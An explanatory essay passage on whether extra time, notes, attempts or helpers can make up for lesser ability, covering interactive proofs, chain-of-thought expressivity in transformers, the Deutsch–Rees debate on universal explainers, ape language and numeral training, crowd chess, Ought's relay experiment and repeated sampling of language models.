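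In a familiar example, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. His friend claims that they differ. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess and would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can therefore be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

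Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved in 1990 that this approach lets the checker verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if finding the answer takes exponentially long. The checker needs only coin tosses and an amount of time limited in the same way. One such problem is working out who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

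A weak mind can therefore use a more capable partner to recognise right answers to problems well beyond those it could solve alone. It doesn't need to trust the partner, who may be trying to deceive it. But the partner must be unable to predict the coin tosses, the weak mind must remember the replies and do its own arithmetic without mistakes, and the problem must be stated exactly. The colour-blind man also doesn't learn what red looks like from checking his partner's answers.

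### Transformers with and without notes

Transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, are a current example of what notes can add. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token, which is a word or part of one. If it has to answer at once, the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another, however long the question is. It can instead write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers.

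*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of intermediate steps affects what a transformer can compute. The table gives its main results, except for the last row, which comes from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

| Intermediate steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can compute |
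|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot imitate every finite-state machine |
| Logarithm of the input length | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to the input length | About 1,000 | Can imitate any finite-state machine |
| Any fixed power of the input length | A million, for the square | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in such an amount of time |
| Unlimited | No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

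With the square of the input length, for example, a transformer can tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. The top two rows depend on unproved conjectures that most computer scientists believe. The results describe what some transformer could do with ideal settings, on inputs of every length.

If the conjectures hold, neither a finite-state machine nor a transformer that must answer at once is simply weaker than the other. Suppose someone reads out a long list of rearrangements of five cups, each drawn from a set of 60, and asks for the final order, which is also one of 60. A finite-state machine with 60 states can find it by updating the order after each rearrangement. Under the conjectures, a transformer that must answer at once cannot do this for lists of every length. But it can compare the number of a's and b's in a string, which no finite-state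 machine can do for every length, because the transformer's layers can take averages over the whole input.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on the mathematical version of the cup puzzle. Models that wrote down the running order solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these notes before the models answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had never used notes did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, and extra layers only let them handle longer lists before failing. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that no training method can get round this limit.

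They also erased the chains of thought of publicly available models on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, since nobody knows how well a transformer could do on those problems without a chain of thought, and models that normally rely on one may do badly without it for other reasons. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not reduce accuracy, perhaps because the finished text often states the answer explicitly.

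Blank tokens are a less demanding substitute for the notes a transformer writes in a chain of thought. They let it do more work in parallel but don't give it more steps in sequence. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) finds that this padding helps and that running the layers repeatedly helps further, but that a chain of thought is still more powerful if standard conjectures hold. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that if numerical precision stays fixed as inputs get longer, a padded transformer can't always tell even which of two symbols appears more often.

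Other recent work has brought the theory closer to real models. Earlier proofs of universality used a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves universality for the form that developers use, but its construction can be exponentially slower than the Turing machine it imitates. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) avoids this slowdown by letting the model grow slightly as the computation gets longer, and its construction works with the coarse rounding that is common in practice.

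Real models can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long chain of thought will eventually exceed that limit. Brösamle and Eckstein studied models that periodically stop to write a summary and continue from that alone. Small models of this kind reliably solved very hard Sudoku puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the notes grew too long. The researchers warn that training may not find a solution even if a transformer can express it.

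Work by Lewandowski and his co-authors shows how little universality guarantees. They found a prompt that made Meta's Llama 4 correctly follow all 1,857 rules of a universal system similar to a Turing machine. With a growing text as its memory, the model could therefore carry out any computation. They then got the same result with untrained networks, which can't answer even simple questions. To do this, they trained two smaller networks to translate symbols into and out of a suitable code.

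Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that language models' failures at planning or logic do not come from an inherent limit on what they can compute. This is right in the sense that, given enough memory, some prompt would get a universal model through the necessary steps. But somebody has to find that prompt, and for a new problem, finding it may take most of the effort. Bostrom's twenty poodles could likewise run a genius's program only if someone else supplied it.

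### Minds that are finite and make mistakes

Chimpanzees, humans and real computers all have finite memories and supplies of paper, so strictly speaking none of them is universal. The theorems about finite-state machines also concern tasks with infinitely many cases, such as comparing the number of a's and b's in strings of every length. A finite-state machine with enough states can do any one finite task. Even the proof that there is no largest prime number is a fixed string of symbols that a simple machine could print. The theory therefore can't show that a particular proof is beyond a chimpanzee. It is more useful for asking whether an animal has a method that keeps working as the problems get longer.

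Errors are a more practical obstacle. A person who makes one mistake in every thousand steps has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one, and only about 1 chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000. If three such people did each step independently and went with the majority, they would make about three mistakes in a million steps and have a 97 percent chance of completing 10,000 steps without one. This works only if each person is right most of the time and someone organises the voting.

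The theorems also assume that the machine follows its rules. A person can choose to follow instructions she finds pointless, and keep at it for hours. Whether people are universal in a richer sense than this is a separate question. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a chimpanzee has even this basic ability. Researchers could teach one to repeatedly remove a red counter and a blue counter together until one colour ran out, and then point to the colour that was left. If it learned this with rows of ten and still did it correctly with rows of two hundred, it would be using the counters on the table as external memory.

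## Whether humans have passed a threshold that chimpanzees have not

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, said in a remark quoted by the website Daily Grail that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, and that there could likewise be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains". The physicist David Deutsch disagrees. He thinks humans have passed a threshold that chimpanzees have not, and that any mind past it can come to understand everything that can be explained. If he is right, a more capable mind might understand things sooner than we do, but we could learn anything it understood.

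### Computing something and understanding it

*In the beginning* (Rees, 2010) suggests that physicists may never understand the basic nature of space and time because the mathematics is too hard. But Rees expects us to reach the limits of our understanding first with very complex systems, above all our own brains. *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding* (Rees, 2014) argues that our brains evolved to deal with things of about human size. Rees finds it remarkable that they can make sense of atoms and galaxies, and thinks it would be self-centred to assume that they can make sense of everything.

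One objection is that a computer could in principle work out anything that happens in nature. Rees accepts this in *What are the limits of human understanding?* but replies that computing something is different from comprehending it. For example, a machine might find the recipe for a better superconductor by calculating the properties of millions of materials, without anyone needing to understand why that one works.

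His other example is the Mandelbrot set. A number *c* belongs to the set if the results never grow without limit when you start with 0 and repeatedly square the result and add *c*. For example, −1 belongs because the results alternate between −1 and 0 for ever, but 1 does not, because they run 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing. When mathematicians apply this test to every point on a plane, the points that belong form an endlessly intricate pattern. Nobody could picture it from the rule alone, although a modest computer can draw it.

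This shows that people can't picture everything they can define. It is weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because people learned a lot about the set once computers had drawn it. In 1982, for example, mathematicians proved that the set is all in one piece, even though it looks scattered.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch answered Rees's remark in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

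1. If another mind could understand something that humans can't, humans must either lack speed and memory or have the wrong kind of mind.
2. Computers and written records can make up for any lack of speed and memory.
3. To say that only a different kind of mind could explain part of the world amounts to saying that the world can't be explained.
4. The world can be explained.
5. Therefore, humans can understand anything that any other mind can.

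In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch supports the second premise with the computational universality of human brains. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. If an alien had a special part of its brain for mathematical insight, that part could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that computed the right signals could therefore replace it, and we could fit one to ourselves.

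However, fitting such a device would change a person's means of learning, and if that is allowed, a chimpanzee could have the operation too. Deutsch accepts this. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind, despite its smaller memory, if someone rearranged its neurons in enough detail, though he thinks it would be highly immoral to create a person in such a poor brain. In his view, the species differ less in their hardware than in the program that runs on it, and the human program makes us *universal explainers*, beings that can come to understand anything that can be explained.

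*The Beginning of Infinity*, a Physics Today review of Deutsch's book, reports that Deutsch calls an explanation good if it accounts for what we observe, survives attempts to refute it, and is hard to change without spoiling it. In the Greek myth of Persephone, winter comes because a goddess mourns while her daughter is in the underworld. This explanation is easy to change, since a different goddess with a different grievance would do equally well. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains winter much better, because it also requires Australia to have winter in July, and nobody can drop that detail and keep the rest. Deutsch thinks that believing in a realm only superhuman minds could explain would take us back to myths like Persephone's.

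### Explicable to whom?

The third premise wrongly equates "no human can explain this" with "nobody can explain this". Some other mind might be able to find, test and use an explanation that no human could learn. That mind would obey the laws of physics and its predictions would come true, so there would be nothing supernatural about it.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls Rees's view more scientific than Deutsch's. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, not for understanding black holes, so we should expect them to have limits. This is a sensible starting point, although people have still come to understand a good deal about black holes. The review also argues that physics has already reached our limits, since most physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works and not because it makes sense to them. This is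 less convincing, because a long disagreement about what a theory means can show that the question is hard without showing that no human will ever settle it.

Deutsch's better defence is that anyone who claims something is impossible should explain why. He told Patel that people could call anything impossible without giving a reason, much as they could claim that a robot reciting a script had replaced Patel a minute ago. By contrast, mathematicians' proofs that some questions are undecidable show what the limit is and what follows from it.

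Rees identifies no comparable obstacle, so his suggestion gives us no reason to give up on any particular subject. But he says only that there may be limits, while Deutsch makes the stronger claim that there are none. Deutsch concedes to Patel that this is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute.

If a chimpanzee made this argument, it would conclude that anything chimpanzees can't yet explain either requires more speed and memory, which they could acquire, or is magic. That conclusion would be false, because quantum theory isn't magic and chimpanzees can't understand it. The argument therefore works only for a being that is already a universal explainer, which is what Deutsch needs to show about humans.

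He could reply that no real chimpanzee would make this argument, because it requires the idea of an explanation, and a being with that idea has already crossed the threshold. Chimpanzees do show no sign of discussing the limits of what they can understand. But a six-year-old can say that everything has a reason, and this doesn't show that she could learn every reason there is.

### What supports the claim that people are universal explainers

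Deutsch thinks that human creativity began with a small change that led to unlimited reach, and he argues for this partly from other cases of such a change. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, whereas ten digits are enough to write any whole number if their value depends on their position. Simple computing machines each do one job, but a universal machine can do all their jobs.

These cases show that such jumps happen, but each is universal only within a certain domain. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, yet no finite string of them gives the square root of 2 exactly. An explainer also has to come up with the explanation, whereas a universal computer runs programs that somebody else supplies. A mind might produce new explanations forever and never reach the one that a particular problem requires, just as someone counting in whole numbers forever would never reach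 two and a half.

Humanity's record is better evidence. Rees himself points out that our brains have hardly changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah, yet they have coped with quantum theory and the history of the universe. No other species has extended its understanding so far beyond its everyday surroundings. But the record is biased, because every problem people have solved was within their reach, and nobody knows how many of the unsolved ones are.

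The first species to cross the last threshold would probably build a civilisation before any other had the chance, so its members would find themselves only a little above it. This would explain why the last threshold lies just below our own level, which may otherwise seem too convenient. But we would also expect to be just above the threshold if it were the first of several, so our position doesn't show that it is the last.

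Deutsch's argument also depends on the ability to explain being all or nothing. If there can be limited explainers, humans might be among them. Patel raised this possibility with the example of a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a worktop and jumping on the handle, without having seen anyone do it that way. The cat seems to have guessed how the door works and then tested its guess.

Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain an extremely sophisticated program for moving through places it has never seen, such as undergrowth, and that this program also happens to work on handles. A wolf chasing a rabbit also finds its way through a pattern of trees that no wolf has met before. He doesn't count this as creativity, because another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. A person telling a frightening story about a wolf may be doing something less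 complicated than the wolf does, but the story is new.

This is plausible for cats and wolves, but harder to accept for the chimpanzees at Ngamba Island, which stopped trusting a rattle once they saw that a stone could have caused it. They may have inherited a general rule for handling such evidence, but weighing rival causes is part of how people judge explanations. The experiment therefore gives some support to the idea that explaining comes in degrees. It does not show that a chimpanzee can invent an explanation, since the experimenters provided both possible causes of the noise.

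### Following instructions without understanding them

Some people reach a conclusion like Deutsch's with a shorter argument. In a note in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeats his earlier point that a patient person could carry out any program by hand. If a superintelligent mind is a program, this may seem to imply that the person could think all its thoughts.

The usual objection comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to assemble symbols and pass them out. The symbols are good answers, so the people outside think they are dealing with a Chinese speaker, but the man has understood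 neither the questions nor the answers.

Alan Turing had described a real version in 1948. He wrote a chess program as a list of instructions in English for a person to follow on paper. The person didn't need to know the rules of chess, or even that the symbols stood for chess moves. The encyclopedia also describes a Russian story of 1961 in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small sums, each using the numbers a neighbour passes along. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

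Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, book and symbols understands Chinese. The philosopher David Cole supports this kind of reply by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons might find it hard to believe that together they understand English, since none of them understands it alone.

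We can compare minds without settling that dispute, because the man doesn't understand Chinese even if the whole room does. Someone who carried out a superintelligent program by hand could likewise fail to understand its results. Bostrom's note therefore shows that a person with unlimited time and paper can produce the output of any program, but not that the person can understand it.

Deutsch avoids this mistake because he treats computing and explaining as separate abilities. But the objection still creates some difficulty for his second premise. Paper helps a physicist understand a theory because she can write down the details, work through them, and keep the main idea in her head. Some explanations may have no main idea small enough to keep in mind. The 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. People understand the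 proof's strategy, but nobody has all the cases in mind at once. If an explanation had a million parts and no such strategy, external memory could store it without making anyone understand it.

### Adults who struggle with paperwork

Patel also challenged Deutsch with figures on adult literacy. He said that between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey, which he took to mean that they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such a person could explain quantum computing, or invent the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, which Deutsch co-created. The algorithm takes a function known to give either the same answer for every input or 0 for exactly half the inputs and 1 for the rest, and determines which type it is. With ten-digit binary inputs, an ordinary computer may have to try 513 of them to be certain,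 while a quantum computer needs to evaluate the function only once.

Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage severe enough to rule this out, but that such damage can't explain a group as large as 24 percent. He thinks the others lack certain ideas and habits of thought, or the desire to acquire them. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a foreign country and soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn. He says someone who grew up thinking mainly about pride and fear would have to learn much more than a language to follow quantum computing, including a culture of logic and mathematics.

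The survey is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. *Adult Literacy in America* (1993), the report on its results, notes that many people at the lowest level could total an entry on a deposit slip. About a quarter of people at that level were immigrants, some of whom were still learning English. In many countries, reading also went from a minority skill to a nearly universal one within a few generations. Brains can't have changed much in that time, so the obstacle for most people in the past was a lack of schooling.

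Patel then cited identical twins raised by different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some unknown trait that twins share, and so treat them alike. Different families would then have to react similarly to something researchers have never identified, so genes are a much more likely explanation. But the twin studies compare people who had ordinary upbringings, so they don't show what someone with a low score could learn in a thousand years with a patient teacher.

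Deutsch's reply has another weakness. If we can always attribute a person's failure to a lack of interest or preparation, we can do the same for a chimpanzee, which has no reason to care about quantum computing either. We need separate evidence that people who fail would succeed in better circumstances. There is plenty of such evidence for reading, but very little for inventing an algorithm like Deutsch's, because few people have tried and most of those had already done well at mathematics. The evidence therefore supports a fairly low threshold for learning what others have worked out, but we know much less about who could discover it.

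### Minds with closed subjects

Some philosophers have argued that every mind has subjects it cannot understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. A monkey's mind may be closed to a property that we can grasp, but that doesn't make the property any less real.

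McGinn thinks we may be unable to understand whatever links the brain to consciousness. We know consciousness by introspection, which doesn't reveal the brain, and when we observe the brain we perceive tissue and electrical activity but no experiences. We form new scientific concepts by extending what we perceive, so he thinks studying the brain will only lead to more physical concepts. He concludes that the link is perfectly natural but that we cannot form a concept of it.

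This argument meets Deutsch's demand because it specifies the obstacle. Its weakest step is the claim about how we form concepts. Physicists have developed ideas, such as curved space-time, that are very unlike anything they perceive, and it is hard to be sure in advance how far this process can go.

Jerry Fodor argued more generally in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if a mind's structure limits which concepts it can have, there will be thoughts it can't think. He saw no realistic theory of the mind that avoided such a limit. Even philosophers who derive every concept from the senses rule out concepts that sensations can't provide. Fodor's argument makes some limit likely, but it doesn't show that the limit excludes anything true or important.

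The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. One mystery for a rat is a maze where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but Chomsky says they will never learn this one, because they can't form the concept of a prime. He argues that the limits of a mind come from the same source as its strengths. The genes that let an embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and the inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from scattered examples presumably makes other things hard or impossible to learn. He suggests that free will may be a mystery for us.

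Daniel Dennett replied to all three in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a monkey can't understand what an electron is, but it isn't puzzled, because it can't understand the question either. We understand questions about free will and consciousness well enough to be puzzled by them. Dennett also objects to Chomsky and Fodor on the basis of their own view that a speaker of English can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. If a solution to the problem of consciousness could be written in English, he asks why we couldn't understand the sentences that express it.

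One answer is that someone can understand each sentence of a long argument without understanding the whole, like the clerk who checks a proof line by line. The solution might also need words for concepts that no amount of English could teach us. But Dennett's first reply does weaken the comparison with animals, because we have no example of a species that could state a question precisely but could never understand the answer. Claims that a clearly stated question will always defeat us also have a poor record. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and within about thirty years astronomers were finding out from starlight.

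Dennett's reply works best against mysteries that people have named. Rees is more concerned with phenomena that we are not even aware of, as a monkey is unaware of what stars are. Dennett's reply doesn't address those, because we would have no questions about them.

### Steps that happen only once

In the essay on chimpanzees, humans and AI, Vinding argues that two differences between humans and chimpanzees are steps from zero to one. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one that lets them describe the distant past and calculate the future movements of planets. They also went from having no technology that improves over generations to having technology that harvests enormous amounts of energy and stores knowledge outside the brain. A more capable mind could improve on all this, but it couldn't take the same first steps again. For example, biologists have already discovered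 evolution by natural selection, and Vinding thinks later refinements are unlikely to matter as much.

Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, makes a similar point in answer to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, he says, whereas people can think abstractly and already know a lot about minds in general. Vinding also quotes the technologist Ramez Naam, who gives the example of a computer built around a star. We could calculate how much computing it could do over the star's lifetime, and we know that it couldn't exchange messages with another star faster than light, so a reply from even the nearest neighbour would take more than eight years.

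Although nobody can take the same first step twice, there could be a different first step, towards something as new to us as language would be to a chimpanzee. A reader put this objection to Bostrom in *Science AMA Series* (Bostrom, 2014), an online question session. The reader imagined a chimpanzee philosopher who tries to picture superchimpanzees and thinks of very efficient sticks for catching ants, without considering that superchimpanzees might not care about ants at all. Bostrom agreed that our ideas about superintelligence are quite possibly, even probably, very naive.

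The objection shows that our failure to think of a further step is weak evidence that none exists, since the chimpanzee philosopher would fail in the same way. But the objection isn't evidence that such a step exists. Unlike the chimpanzee philosopher, we can also study the limits of minds in general. We know, for example, that even a superintelligent computer could not solve the halting problem.

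*Superintelligence 5* proposes a more practical approach: list mental talents that humans could have but don't, and work out what people could achieve with them. One such talent might be following a thousand separate lines of thought at once. But we can only list talents we can already describe, so these may be more like improvements on existing abilities than new kinds of ability.

Vinding also uses chess to argue that humans may be closer to the upper limit of ability than people suppose. On the standard rating scale, a beginner is at around 300 and the highest any human has reached is 2882. Estimates put perfect play at around 3600. The best human is therefore about 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below perfection. A 700-point gap is still large, since the weaker player would score less than 2 percent of the available points. Chess also limits how good a player can be,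 because it has fixed rules and a best possible result in every position. Science has no such limit that we know of, so there may be much more room to improve on what humans can do in it.

### What would count as evidence

These views may be testable even though we can't examine an idea that we can't have, because we could notice that somebody else had it. Suppose a machine kept making surprising predictions that came true, and designed devices that worked. People could check its results without following its reasoning, just as a colour-blind man can confirm that two balls differ in colour. They could therefore detect a limit on human understanding without understanding what lay beyond it.

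| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are universal explainers | People manage to learn every explanation that a more capable mind finds, even if it takes them decades | Generations of well-taught people fail to learn an explanation that such a mind uses successfully |
| Some subjects are closed to humans | Brain research shows why people can't form a certain concept | People explain consciousness or another supposed mystery |
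| Language and cumulative technology were the last great first steps | More capable minds do the same kinds of things as humans, only faster and better | Such a mind does something that has no counterpart in human thought |
| There are further steps that we can't see from below | People can confirm a machine's successes but can't say even in outline what it is doing | Very capable minds appear, and people can describe in outline everything they do |

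None of these observations would be conclusive. A generation of failed students might have had poor teachers, and a machine might be bad at explaining itself. Deutsch could always say that people needed more time, so he is right that no experiment could refute his theory outright. Evidence about how brains form concepts would be the most useful, because a limit found there would apply however long the students kept trying.

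Researchers can more easily test whether chimpanzees are below a threshold at all. They could train a large group of chimpanzees over many years to find the causes of unfamiliar effects, gradually giving them fewer clues. For example, the chimpanzees might have to work out why a box opens only when two hidden weights balance. If they got steadily better and began to use the idea of balance in new situations, explaining would look like a skill that comes in degrees. If they had to learn each new box from scratch, however many they had already mastered, Deutsch's threshold would be more plausible.

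## Experiments on replacing ability with time, attempts or numbers

Psychologists have spent years teaching language and numbers to a few apes. A world chess champion played a game against tens of thousands of people, and computer scientists have run weak language models on the same problem thousands of times. In each case the weaker party had extra time, attempts or helpers, so the results are evidence about whether more resources could overcome its failures.

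### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and somebody can recognise a success. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.01, 459 attempts give a 99 percent chance of success. If *p* is one in a million, the same chance takes about 4.6 million attempts. If *p* is zero, no number of attempts will produce a success.

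One success shows that *p* is above zero, but a run of failures only makes high values of *p* unlikely, so showing that *p* is zero is much harder. For each length of run, the table gives the value of *p* at which that many failures in a row would happen 5 percent of the time. Lower values remain plausible.

| Failures in a row | Values of *p* that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | Up to 63 percent |
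| 10 | Up to 26 percent |
| 100 | Up to 3 percent |
| 10,000 | Up to 0.03 percent |

A run of failures, however long, can't establish that the chance of success, *p*, is zero, because some positive value will fit the run almost as well. The S-shaped curve that relates ability to success can't settle this either, because using it means assuming that *p* is never zero.

If nobody can recognise a success, a group has to choose its answer some other way, and voting can be worse than asking one member at random. Suppose 101 people, whose mistakes are independent, vote on a yes-or-no question. If each has a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time. That rises to about 98 percent if each has a 60 percent chance. On a question with many possible answers, 40 percent may be enough for the group to choose correctly, because the wrong votes may be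 spread over several answers.

### Years of teaching for apes

The tests that compared apes with young children took a few hours per animal. A few apes have had years of lessons.

Nim, a chimpanzee born in 1973, lived among people and was taught sign language for almost four years. The psychologist Herbert Terrace ran the project, hoping to show that an ape could learn to make sentences. Nim learned about 125 signs and often used several in a row, and at first Terrace thought the project had succeeded. But children's sentences get longer as they learn, whereas Nim's sequences stayed at an average of between about 1.1 and 1.6 signs. His longest sequence had 16 signs, but it contained only the signs for "give", "eat", "orange", "me" and "you". Video recordings also showed that he often copied signs his teacher had just made. Terrace concluded in 1979 that Nim had not learned to make sentences.

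Another ten years of the same lessons would probably have changed little, since the average length of Nim's utterances had stopped rising. However, Nim had about 60 different teachers, which might have held back a child too.

A bonobo called Kanzi, born in 1980, did better with a different upbringing. The psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pointing at symbols on a board. His mother learned little, but Kanzi, who had been playing nearby, picked up some of the symbols without lessons. He also came to understand a good deal of spoken English. When he was eight, the researchers gave him 660 spoken requests, many so unusual that he had probably never heard them before. He carried out about 72 percent correctly, compared with about 66 percent for a two-year-old girl.

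This result shows that one ape's plateau, such as Nim's, is a poor guide to what apes can learn, although Kanzi belonged to another species, so his upbringing may not explain the whole difference. Even so, only about a tenth of Kanzi's own messages combined two or more symbols. When the linguist Robert Truswell reanalysed the requests, he found that Kanzi succeeded on only about 22 percent of those that named two things to fetch or hand over together, compared with about 68 percent for the girl. Kanzi often dealt with one object and ignored the other. He may have had trouble with sentence structure, or he may just have forgotten half of the request.

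The numeral training of Ai, the chimpanzee whose son Ayumu did so well on the memory test, is more direct evidence on whether time can replace ability. She began training in Japan in the late 1970s. By 1985 she could choose the right numeral for groups of up to six objects, and she later learned the numerals up to 9 and then zero. This took about twenty years, although she spent much of that time on other experiments.

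Children also start slowly. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. She learns what "one" means, then takes several months to learn "two" and several more to learn "three". At around three and a half or four, she works out that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. After that, she can learn a new number just by learning the next word in the list. Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch pointed out in a 2002 review that chimpanzees had shown no such change. Each new numeral took them about as long to learn as the one before.

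Like the woman who counts aloud, Ai could eventually have reached any particular numeral at that rate, though a hundred of them might have taken two centuries. She did not learn the rule that makes further lessons unnecessary, and twenty years produced no visible progress toward it. This looks more like a true zero than anything in Kanzi's record, but it comes from one animal taught by one method.

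Irene Pepperberg and Susan Carey reported in 2012 that Alex, a grey parrot, could already say how many objects were in a group of up to six. He then learned the words for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 7 comes after 6 and 8 after 7. Without further training, he used the new words correctly for groups of seven and eight objects. He seems to have made much the same inference as children do, though only for two numbers. Alex had learned spoken words and the chimpanzee Ai had not, so a chimpanzee might also make the inference with training that nobody has tried.

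### Fifty thousand players against a champion

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join the other side. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, choosing each move by plurality vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

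Voting alone doesn't explain why the game was so close, since Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996. For the 1999 game, the organisers set up a forum where the voters could discuss moves and recruited four strong teenage players to recommend them. One of the four, Irina Krush, kept a growing record of the moves people had suggested on the forum and the replies that refuted them. The voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, including the 18th, when the other three advisers all preferred a different move.

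Most of these voters could not have found the moves themselves, but many could probably follow an argument for one. This brought the crowd closer to being able to recognise good answers than a simple vote would have. But thousands of people who trust the same adviser will make the same mistake. Later computer analysis showed that the position after the 50th move was a draw with perfect play. On the 54th move, the voters followed Krush's recommendation and played a losing move, although another adviser had recommended one that would have kept the draw.

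The crowd clearly had some chance of a draw, since one was still within reach so late in the game. But the game is weak evidence that numbers can replace ability, because several grandmasters and many chess programs helped the crowd. A better test would use 50,000 beginners without experts or computers. If they lost a single game, that would not show whether they had one chance in a thousand or none. So they would have to play many games, and they would have to do so without improving, or the experiment would measure what they could learn.

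### Ten minutes per person

The research organisation Ought split work between people who each had very little time, to find out whether a group can solve a hard problem if each member works only on a small part of it. Ought (2018) describes a web application called Relay, in which participants took turns working on a shared document under a strict time limit.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems in relay. Each person had ten minutes on a problem, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen it. The problems required both some mathematics and a working program. A simple example is counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The researchers estimated that one of these programmers would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

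The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in a combined 48 hours of work. If the researchers' estimate was right, people working alone could have solved at least 32 in that time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the relay, because the volunteers spread their effort over many problems and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

The longest chain had 41 people and failed, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. Someone wrote the line early on, everyone after them inherited it, and nobody had time to understand the whole program and find the error. One volunteer recalled opening ten-page documents that took the full ten minutes to read. The volunteer made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

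The chance of success was clearly not zero, since four chains succeeded and the programmers could have solved such problems alone with more time. The attempts formula does not describe the relay well because the turns were not independent. A forty-first person adds much less if they inherit the same mistake than if they start afresh. Goldhaber and Evans warn against drawing general conclusions, since the players were inexperienced and might have learned to divide the work better.

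AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of AI, claims more generally that companies can do far more than any individual, but only when the work divides into parts that one person can do. It argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably fail to invent general relativity. The relay gives this some support, because the players did best when someone had already divided up the work, and dividing it up often required understanding the whole. But nobody has run the experiment with physicists. The physicists would also have decades instead of the relay's ten minutes, and could learn from one another, so they might not stay average.

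### Ten thousand attempts by a language model

Language models are much better suited to this sort of experiment. A researcher can run the same model on the same problem thousands of times, and because the model has no memory of earlier attempts, the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of problems that models solved in at least one of their attempts. The models were small or are now out of date. The table gives some of the results, in percent. GitHub is a site where programmers share code and report faults in it.

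| Model | Problems | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Programming contests | 0.02 | 7.1 (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics | 0.27 | 57 (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Faults reported on GitHub | 15.9 | 56 (250 attempts) |
| All eight Pythia models | Programming contests | 0 | 0 (10,000 attempts) |

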